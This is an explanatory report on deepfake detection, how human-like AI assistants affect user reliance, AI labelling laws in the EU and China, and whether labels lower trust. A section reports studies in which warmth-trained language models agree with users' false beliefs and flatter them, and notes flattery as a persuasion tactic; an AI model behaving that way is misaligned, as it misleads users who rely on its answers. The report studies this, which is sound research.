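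A third group saw the same videos as the second, but Lewis and colleagues warned them that at least one was a deepfake and asked them to pick out the fakes. Only 21.6 per cent picked the deepfake alone, while 45 per cent picked more than one video. Altogether, 78.4 per cent labelled at least one genuine video as fake.

This was a demanding test, because someone who caught the deepfake but also labelled a genuine video as fake counted as wrong. A person who judged each video with 65 per cent accuracy would get all five right only 12 per cent of the time. Among participants who chose just one video, 39.3 per cent chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so they had some ability to spot the fake, but far too little to rely on.

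Lewis and colleagues suspect that the warning made people doubt genuine videos too, as Label A did in the earlier example. The experiment can't confirm this, because the unwarned groups answered a different question. The wording "at least one" may also have encouraged people to choose several.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made videos in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. One version showed the original actor, and the other had a different actor's face swapped in. Viewers who received no warning rated how likely the video was to be a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). They rated the real version 0.33 and the fake 0.27. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

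Other viewers read a notice that their video was a deepfake, whether or not it was. They gave the fake 1.88 and the real video 0.97. A later experiment used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Viewers who read the same notice gave the fake 0.76 and the real version −0.39. The notice was identical for both versions, so the difference probably came from something people saw in the videos once they were looking for it.

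The older finding that unprompted viewers overlook a good fake therefore still has support, although people who are looking for one can do better than chance. Today's best fakes may well be harder to spot than those tested. Clark and Lewandowsky planned these experiments in 2023 and 2024, and video software has improved since. The voice recordings that Ivory and colleagues tested in 2026 also date from 2024. Clark and Lewandowsky also cite evidence that people are worse at spotting deepfakes in two common situations, when they watch on a small screen and when they agree with what the speaker says.

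### Confidence is a poor guide

Viewers who are sure they can recognise a fake are often wrong. In Lewis's experiment, confidence had no detectable relationship with success. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) also reports overconfidence in a study of 125 people, including 36 with exceptional face-recognition skills.

Miller and colleagues found that participants who mistook more synthetic faces for human ones were more confident. The worst performers also had the least insight into their errors, on a measure that allows for a habit of answering "human". This matters because confident participants also made fewer mistakes about real faces, so they may simply have answered "human" more often. Misreading the clues could explain the poor insight, since someone who takes regular features as proof that a face is human will feel most certain about the most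 misleading synthetic faces.

Ivory and colleagues found that participants were somewhat more confident when they judged faces correctly, averaging 3.83 on a five-point scale when they were right and 3.51 when they were wrong. For voices, the averages were 3.83 and 3.74, so confidence was almost no guide to accuracy. Participants were slightly more confident about voices than faces overall, although they classified only 54 per cent of voices correctly. People who were good at judging faces were not reliably better at judging voices, so someone who can spot a generated face may still be fooled by a cloned voice on the radio.

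### Trusting a face and believing what it says

The trust ratings for faces are first impressions of strangers who said nothing, and participants had nothing to lose by being wrong. In the voice experiments, the speakers read sentences about rainbows. An advantage of a third of a point on a seven-point scale might disappear once a presenter says something that viewers can check against what they already know. Breviglieri and colleagues, who used news, found no clear difference in trust between an AI anchor and a human one.

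People can also recognise a fake and still believe what it says. Most of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants still relied on the confession after reading a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. Disbelieving a fake isn't always right either, because its script may be accurate.

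## Do people rely too much on AI assistants that seem human?

AI assistants are seldom presented as people, and most users know they are talking to software. A voice, face, name or friendly manner might still lead users to accept more of what an assistant tells them, but in experiments these features affect how people feel about the assistant more than whether they take its advice. Friendly wording is a partial exception, and training a model to be friendly can also make it wrong more often.

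### A voice, and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues tested two human-like cues on 2,165 American adults. Each participant put 20 ready-made questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Some only read the answers, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

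People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, but they did not find the system more trustworthy overall and were just as likely to want to check its answers elsewhere. Wanting to check is the closest of these measures to reliance, so the voice seems to have made people believe the answers more without making them less careful.

The word "I" had no general effect, but it made information about medicines seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, and information about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" sounded like an expert when the topic was medicines and like somebody's opinion when it was careers.

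Participants who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy, but the two ratings partly measure the same thing because the human-likeness questionnaire included an item on competence. The correlation is therefore limited evidence that seeming human earns trust. The voice raised human-likeness scores by less than one point out of 25.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same cues on 1,530 Americans aged 18 to 78 in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. According to Google Research, the voice again raised perceived accuracy, with no sign that its effect differed between generations, and using "I" again had no general effect.

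The finding about voices is therefore fairly solid, but everyone in the 2024 experiment received the same answers, so it can't show whether a voice makes people believe more wrong answers. A review described in LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI* gives some reason for concern, since it concluded that people overestimate what a system can do more when its voice is more lifelike.

### A face or a name

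Assistants with names usually have other humanlike features too. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The mind in the machine*, found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it was called Iris and spoke with a recorded human voice. Either the name or the voice could have produced the effect.

*To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI*, published by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, reports two conjoint studies, which vary several features at once to work out how much each contributes to people's judgements. They covered name, appearance, voice and communication style, and found significant effects for voice and communication style. *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, by Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, found that simple cues neither made an automated agent seem human nor improved trust in it.

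In *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), participants worked towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human, and the quality of the partner's advice varied. Participants reported more trust in the more human-like partners, but whether they took the advice depended only on how good it was. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have overestimated the human-like partners' influence.

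*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis that tested belief in false information, also found that appearance made no difference. In two experiments, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with misleading details, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's looks did not affect how much the false details misled people, even when the experimenters drew attention to how much participants trusted the robot. The unease that almost-human faces can cause therefore gave no protection. However, people in experiments like this may confuse what they read with what they saw, in which case trust in the source would matter little. A talking avatar might also have more influence than a robot whose statement people read.

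### Trust after an assistant makes mistakes

A human-like adviser might keep people's trust for longer after it starts making mistakes. De Visser and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which advice from a computer, an avatar or a human gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, especially when people were more uncertain. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, these differences in trust largely disappeared.

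Such resilience makes sense if the mistakes are temporary. But in these experiments the advice kept getting worse, so people who kept their trust were relying on an adviser that no longer deserved it.

The effect may not be robust. In a later replication, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, all of which became less reliable. The decline in trust differed between advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

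Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human participants as advisers on reasoning questions, and found that people went along with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. This suggests that seeming human isn't the main reason people rely on an adviser. In the earlier rounds, both kinds of adviser argued for the right answer either every time or half the time, so a better record doesn't explain the model's advantage. The model may have argued more skilfully, or people may have expected software to know more about physics and probability.

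A good record also helped the model more than it helped the humans. In another experiment, a conversation with the model was much more persuasive than a bare statement of its recommended answer. Talking like a person may therefore make an assistant more influential, because it can respond to objections, even if looking human does not.

### Human-like chatbots in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested several humanlike cues together on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Most of the team worked at Google, which makes its own chatbots.

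Researchers tested two sets of human-like features, one for presentation and one for manner, on the same model, GPT-4o. The presentation features included a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The manner features included warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. Participants chatted in their own language about everyday subjects such as food with a chatbot that had both sets, one or neither. They then played a game with real rewards, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

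The two sets together raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.4 on a five-point scale and the number of messages people sent by 0.25 standard deviations. But people entrusted practically the same number of points, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. This experiment ruled out any difference in trust larger than 0.2 standard deviations, the limit Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had set, whereas Breviglieri's experiment with newsreaders could not establish that trust was equal.

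They suggest that trust failed to rise because the features didn't change how intelligent and competent people thought the chatbot was. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also found that people rated AI advisers as equally competent with and without a more human-like presentation. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish believing that a model has experiences, such as emotions, from believing that it is intelligent. A friendly manner could encourage people to believe that a model has experiences without convincing them that it is intelligent, and only its intelligence would be much of a reason to accept its facts.

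Results differed between countries. Human-like features made Brazilians say they trusted AI more and were more likely to use it again. In Japan, the human-like presentation without the warm manner lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

The contrast could also be due to chance. Each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users per country, and the analysis compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five of these would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if the features had no effect anywhere. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

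People also have little chance to accept a harmful falsehood in a chat about food. The game measured general willingness to trust a chatbot, and the researchers note that people might respond differently when they want medical or financial advice, or when the chatbot has a voice or a body.

### Friendly wording and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's warmth and the accuracy of its answers. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, arranged at random.

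Roughly half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same answer, rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and emotional language, and offer to explore the topic further. All participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, but warmth did not increase agreement with right answers. Warmth therefore made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues think the friendly tone swayed people who were uncertain.

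This is the most direct evidence that a human-like cue can increase over-reliance, but the experiment was fairly small. Each style produced only about 300 responses to wrong answers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The contrast in warmth was also modest, because participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. They rated it 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

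Participants still relied too much on the chatbot when they could check its answers. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and this depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the particular answer. Those who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This may be because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so people who searched could easily find the same mistake again.

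The same team found a different effect on opinions in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In the study, 407 people read about a fictional city threatened by floods and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts in a warm or neutral tone, with or without references to the participant's job or hobbies.

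The neutral, impersonal assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal references reduced the assistant's influence on people's confidence in the experts, but adding both restored that influence. Neither made a detectable difference to decisions. With every version, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

People who changed their minds weren't necessarily relying too much on the AI, because the researchers had designed the problem to have no correct answer. The two experiments' results are also compatible. Emojis may seem harmless in a quiz but out of place in an argument about flood defences, where people might take them as a sign that the assistant isn't serious.

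Other evidence links a pleasant manner to trust but is less conclusive about reliance. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that a model's warmth, competence and ability to understand a user's point of view all predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was objectively worse.

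In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The researchers did not choose whom the advisers flattered, so the association may exist partly because advisers flattered people who were already starting to agree with them.

### What models know and what users think they know

An assistant can also sound knowledgeable by giving a long, fluent explanation. To test how well people judge such answers, Steyvers and colleagues had 301 Americans read language models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the probability that each was correct.

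The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. Users don't normally see these numbers. To measure how far confidence departs from accuracy, they grouped answers by confidence level and calculated the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

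For example, suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in each of 60 answers, and 60 per cent of those are correct. They are 50 per cent confident in each of another 40, and 45 per cent of those are correct. The error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5, or 20 percentage points.

People's error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions it came mainly from overconfidence. But the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. Someone with a reasonable idea of how a model usually performs would have looked overconfident on this selection of questions.

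A second result doesn't have that weakness. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people's confidence scored only about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence scores contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it.

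In the second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the answers and how certain they sounded. For one model, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was, a difference small enough to be chance. The written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had much the same effect.

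In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right in 39 per cent of those cases. Rejecting more of the model's answers would not have helped them without a better sense of which answers to doubt and some knowledge of what to choose instead.

The models in these experiments included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old. Newer models are right more often, so a user's high confidence is more often justified. But their remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot.

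### Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate

In the quiz experiment, the researchers made the warm and neutral chatbots equally accurate. Developers who make a model warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

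The team at the Oxford Internet Institute began with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to be warmer, for example by adding empathy and validating language, while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained each of the five models on the rewritten conversations so that it would produce similar replies, a method known as supervised fine-tuning.

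The researchers asked the original and warm versions the same questions, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, and all had verifiable answers. Another model scored the replies, and the researchers checked its scores against human judgements.

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, including 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. When the researchers added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions, the gap between the original and warmth-trained models widened in most cases.

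| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. In one example from the paper, a user feels low and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) describes a warm model that called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack, where most models would dismiss it as a hoax remedy.

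Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Training can damage a model's general abilities, but the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Adjusting for the warm replies' shorter length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

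In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so training on new conversations did not by itself cause the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, could also increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

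Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to avoid contradiction, because in human conversation people often soften unwelcome truths to spare somebody's feelings. People who rate models' replies may reinforce this by preferring a pleasant answer to a correct one.

The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten training messages against the originals, which could miss subtle changes. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while making it friendlier, the models may have learned from less accurate examples, and more careful rewriting might avoid some of the harm. The team's 2025 preprint had a more definite title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, than the published version, which has "can reduce accuracy". The researchers do not claim in the published version that every way of making a model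 warm would have this effect.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models more likely to produce harmful material when users try to extract it. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that warm models and the original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. To test whether the training data causes the increase, Cheung and Yang pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies so that the model does not learn to associate warmth with agreement.

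Kirk and colleagues found the same link between warmth and flattery when they steered a model towards warmth without retraining it.

### How trust can hold steady while accuracy falls

A hypothetical example shows how the effects on users and on models could combine. Suppose a neutral assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its users accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Suppose warmth training then adds 7 errors, and the friendlier tone leads users to accept 70 per cent of wrong answers but doesn't change how often they accept right ones.

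| | Neutral assistant | Warm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 100 | 80 | 73 |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 19 |
| Acceptance | 84% | 85% |
| Gap between acceptance and accuracy, in points | +4 | +12 |

Users accept almost the same share of answers from both assistants, so a survey of how often they follow the advice would find almost no difference. But with one assistant they end up with over 50% more false beliefs than with the other, and the gap between their trust and the assistant's accuracy is three times as large.

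The gap would widen even if the tone had no effect on users. If they still accepted 60 per cent of wrong answers, they would believe 16 falsehoods, and the gap would be 9 points. The finding that human-like design does not raise trust is therefore only partly reassuring, because over-reliance can also grow if the assistant becomes less accurate while trust stays the same.

These figures combine results from different experiments. The chatbots in the quiz had fixed accuracy, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained answered test questions rather than questions from real users. If people asked their own questions of both an original model and its warm version, researchers could see whether they notice the decline in accuracy. Without feedback they might not, particularly if the warm version's mistakes agree with what they already believe.

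## What must audiences be told about AI, and do they notice?

People often fail to recognise a synthetic presenter or a cloned voice, so lawmakers have begun to require disclosure. The European Union and China both have detailed rules in force, and South Korea, India, New York and California have also adopted rules. The EU places the duty to disclose on those who build and use AI systems, while China also places part of it on the platforms that carry the content.

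### Who must disclose, and when

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. The official text (European Commission, *Article 50*) distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. China's rules are in its central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025.

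| Rule | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | How visible the notice must be | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, interactive AI | Provider | A system deals directly with people | Clear, by the first interaction | Cases where it is obvious; some police work |
| EU, deep fakes | Deployer | Realistic AI-made or altered images, sound or video | Clear, by the first exposure | Personal, non-professional use; some police work; lighter rules for art and satire |
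| EU, published text | Deployer | AI-made or altered text on matters of public interest | Clear, by the first exposure | Human review plus editorial responsibility; personal use; some police work |
| China | AI services, platforms and users who publish | AI-generated content online | Conspicuous, in or around the content | A service may omit the visible label if a user asks and accepts the duty to add one |

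Providers in the EU must also give AI-generated content a machine-readable mark, which software can detect but viewers usually can't see. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed only the marking requirement, and only for systems already on the market, until 2 December 2026. That date has passed, so the whole article now applies. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Nobody has to go back and label deep fakes made before August 2026.

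The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or altered content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An invented newsreader is not obviously an existing person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include anyone who could plausibly exist, and specifically mention realistic AI avatars. On this reading, Marcus Sterling, Mirage's invented anchor, would be a deep fake, while a green-haired cartoon like Ananova probably would not, because few viewers would take it for a real person. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "existing" more narrowly.

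Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), deployers should show an icon with the letters "AI" in a clear spot, such as the top right corner, where people can recognise it without clicking anything. In a video, the icon should appear at the start, after every interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. Deployers are encouraged, but not required, to keep it on screen throughout. Audio without a screen needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning.

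In China, an AI service must put a notice on a video's opening screen and around the player, and may add others in the middle or at the end. It must also put a hidden label naming itself in the file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with a file). Platforms then check for that label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't, but the uploader says the content is AI-generated, they tell viewers that it may be. If there is no label or declaration but platforms detect other traces of AI, they tell viewers that they suspect the content is AI-generated.

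Platforms don't have to look for those other traces. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator, said the rules left out compulsory detection to keep costs manageable.

### A broadcaster's avatar

Suppose a European broadcaster uses AI to draft a news script, has an editor check it, and gives it to a lifelike avatar to read. The broadcaster can publish the script on its website without a label, because an editor has reviewed it and the company takes responsibility for it. But it must label the video of the avatar, because the exemption for edited material covers only text. The lighter rules for creative work don't apply either, because the European Commission excludes news reporting from them and applies the ordinary rules to anything that mixes information with entertainment.

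The label must also come early. Channel 4 revealed at the end of *Dispatches* that its presenter didn't exist, which would be too late under Article 50.

If the broadcaster posted the video on a Chinese platform, it would have to declare that AI had made it, even if the editor had checked the script carefully, because China's measures contain no exemption for editorial review.

### An anonymous account with an invented newsreader

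The European labelling rules depend on who runs the account. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission's examples include individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the videos counts as a professional. A channel funded by advertising must therefore label its AI newsreader, but a hobbyist need not, however many people the videos mislead.

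The exemption seems to have become clearer, and possibly wider, during drafting. In June, Garina (2026) analysed the draft guidelines in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* and thought that an individual who publicly spread deep fakes about matters of public interest might still have to disclose them. The final version, published in July, lists individuals' deep fakes on social media as exempt without that qualification.

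Article 50 of the EU AI Act would require a paid propaganda team outside Europe to label its videos if it expected Europeans to see them. The European Commission treats posting on the open internet as enough to meet that condition, but a regulator can't fine a team it can't identify. Platforms that only host the videos aren't deployers, so Article 50 doesn't require them to label anything. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists prominent markings among the steps that the largest platforms may take to reduce the risks they create.

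On a Chinese platform, the same account would have to declare that its videos were AI-generated, whether or not it made money. If it didn't, the platform could still detect the hidden label in the file's metadata. But if someone filmed the screen and uploaded the recording, the new file would lack that metadata, and viewers would see a warning only if the platform detected other signs of AI generation. If the account holder had asked the AI service for an unlabelled copy, the service would have to keep a record of the request for at least six months.

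### An assistant with a human voice

Companies that provide voice assistants in the EU must make sure users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission limits this exception to situations with almost no doubt, and does not assume that people will recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist. A natural-sounding voice makes the exception harder to claim. The exception would cover a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a helpline open to the public.

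A spoken sentence at the start of the conversation telling users they are talking to an AI satisfies the rule, but a tone alone, a line in the terms and conditions, or the word "assistant" does not. One notice is usually enough, though the European Commission thinks reminders are probably necessary for AI companions and for advice on health or money. The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it.

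These notices apply to the conversation as a whole rather than to each answer. If a user asks for today's news, the assistant doesn't have to label its summary as AI-written, because a reply only one person can see is not a publication.

China's present measures require a conspicuous notice in the assistant's interface or in the audio itself. The Cyberspace Administration has proposed stricter rules for "digital humans", its term for computer-generated people. Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026) reports that the draft would require prominent labels on all such content. The label would have to stay in view throughout interactive services, including voice chat, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026). The public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's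 *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) then listed the draft as still being processed.

### How many people see a label?

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, an average of 24 per cent of people across nine countries said they had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week, Simon reports. By comparison, 57 per cent had come across AI-generated answers or summaries in search engines.

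The 24 per cent figure depends on how many people were shown a labelled item and how many of those noticed and remembered the label. If 80 per cent of people had been shown a label, only 30 per cent of them recalled it, and labels need to be more conspicuous. If only 30 per cent had been shown one, 80 per cent of them recalled it, and labels mainly need to be more common. The survey is consistent with both possibilities, but an eye-tracking study, or a surprise question straight after a video, could show which is right. The average is also weak evidence about the effect of Article 50, because only three of the nine countries (Denmark, Finland and France) are in the EU.

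Companies' promises give a rough idea of who intends to label. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the code for providers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Synthesia, which makes AI avatars. A separate list of 192 deployers includes Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. Signing is voluntary and these organisations have reputations to protect, so the lists are little guide to the accounts most likely to deceive. In China, an official from the regulator reported that the major platforms had complied quickly and that labelling had grown fast. An independent count of unlabelled videos would be better evidence than the regulator's own assessment.

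People can miss a label even when one is present. The European Commission tested several designs for its AI icon on people in several EU countries and found all of them highly noticeable. Icons with a word such as "modified" beside the letters "AI" did significantly better than those without, so the final icons for fully generated and partly altered content include such a word. But the Commission had not yet published its method when it released the code, and people answering questions about an icon probably look at it more closely than people scrolling through videos. Experiments that make participants read a warning before they watch, such as those by Clark and Lewandowsky, are limited in the same way as a guide to whether people notice labels on their phones.

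Timing also matters, particularly for live channels. Mirage's viewers stayed for about a minute on average. If a similar channel showed its notice for five seconds every five minutes, a viewer who tuned in at a random moment and stayed for exactly one minute would have a chance of (60 + 5) ÷ 300, or about 22 per cent, of being shown it. To reach every such viewer, the channel would have to leave less than a minute between notices. The European Commission recognises that a notice at the start isn't enough when people are likely to join later, but the code doesn't specify how far apart notices may be. Mirage avoided the problem by putting its notice on every frame.

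People stop seeing notices that are always there. The Commission's guidelines mention this habit, known as "banner blindness", as a reason to keep disclosures in proportion. Meta similarly warned when it signed the code that a growing array of labels could risk "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). Meta has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a two-letter label on half the videos in a feed would do little to make any one of them stand out.

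### Better judgement or a right to know?

Lawmakers have two reasons for requiring labels, and the evidence bears on each differently. One is to change behaviour. The European Commission expects people who know they are dealing with AI to "calibrate their trust".

Yet the European Commission's code also states that the label is meant to tell people only that AI made or altered the content, not how trustworthy it is. Both statements can hold only if artificial origin is a useful clue to reliability, and it may not be. In an invented example of 100 synthetic news videos, broadcasters made 60, labelled them all and got 57 right. Anonymous accounts made the other 40, labelled none and got 8 right. Here 95 per cent of the labelled videos are accurate, compared with 20 per cent of the unlabelled ones, so a viewer who trusted labelled videos less would be adjusting in the wrong direction. Honest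 publishers are more likely than liars to obey a labelling law, and that alone would tend to make labelled videos more accurate than unlabelled ones.

The other reason is that people are entitled to know. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, 2026). She added that transparency protects trust, so she was relying on both arguments. Someone who confides in a helpline voice they believe is human has been misled, even if all the advice is sound. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) likewise count simple honesty as a possible purpose of disclosure, alongside informing people and protecting them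 from manipulation.

An experiment showing that labels don't improve judgement would undermine the Commission's prediction, but audiences would still have a right to be told about AI. A label that nobody notices neither improves their judgement nor informs them.

Article 50 mixes two aims, protecting people from unreliable content and being honest with them about what is artificial. The exemption for edited text makes sense only under the first aim, because an editor's review makes a text more reliable but no less artificial. By that logic, the broadcaster's avatar reading the edited script should be exempt too. The duty to label the avatar makes more sense under the second aim, because viewers would otherwise believe that a person was addressing them.

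The right to be told that a presenter is artificial does not extend to who wrote the script or paid for it. The European Commission expects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings, to disclose whom they are acting for, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires nothing similar of a synthetic newsreader. A propagandist could therefore label every frame as AI-generated and remain anonymous.

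The two reasons could also conflict. If labels make people doubt accurate reports, anyone who supports labels to improve people's judgement has grounds to drop or redesign them. Someone who believes audiences have a right to know might still keep the labels and accept the added doubt for the sake of honesty.

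## Do AI labels lower trust in what they are attached to?

News organisations often hesitate to label AI-generated content because they expect audiences to trust it less. Experiments partly support this expectation. On average, labels lower trust slightly or not at all, and they tend to lower trust in the person or outlet behind the content more than in the content itself.

### Forty-seven studies of news

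In May 2026 Lorena Licenji and Julian Hoxha published *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, the review of 47 studies mentioned earlier. Most compared reactions to news by AI and news by journalists. Many used the same text for both and changed only the byline, so in effect they tested the label. Licenji and Hoxha could work out the direction of the effect on credibility in 28 studies and on trust in 15.

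| Effect of naming AI as the author | Credibility | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6 | 0 |
| No difference | 8 | 6 |
| Lower | 5 | 4 |
| Mixed, or dependent on conditions | 9 | 5 |

The results for credibility show no consistent direction. The results for trust look slightly worse, because no study found that AI authorship raised trust, but that could be due to chance. If the six positive results had been spread at random among all 43, there would have been about a 6 per cent chance that none of them were for trust.

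Licenji and Hoxha warn that counting results this way is different from pooling them. A pooled estimate averages the sizes of the effects and gives larger studies more weight. A count treats a study of 40 people like one of 2,000, and it records a small but real effect as "no difference" whenever a study is too small to detect it. The typical study in the review had about 336 participants. Suppose labels lower trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and ten studies of this size test for that effect, each with two equal groups. On average, only four or five would find a significant drop, so a count would make the evidence look divided. Pooling the same ten studies would give a drop of about 0.2, plus or minus 0.07.

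Licenji and Hoxha didn't pool their studies because the studies measured different things and often left out the necessary figures. Sai Wang and Guanxiong Huang did publish a meta-analysis of machine authorship in 2024. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2025), Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues cite it among the evidence that people tend to distrust AI-produced news, especially on political or emotional subjects.

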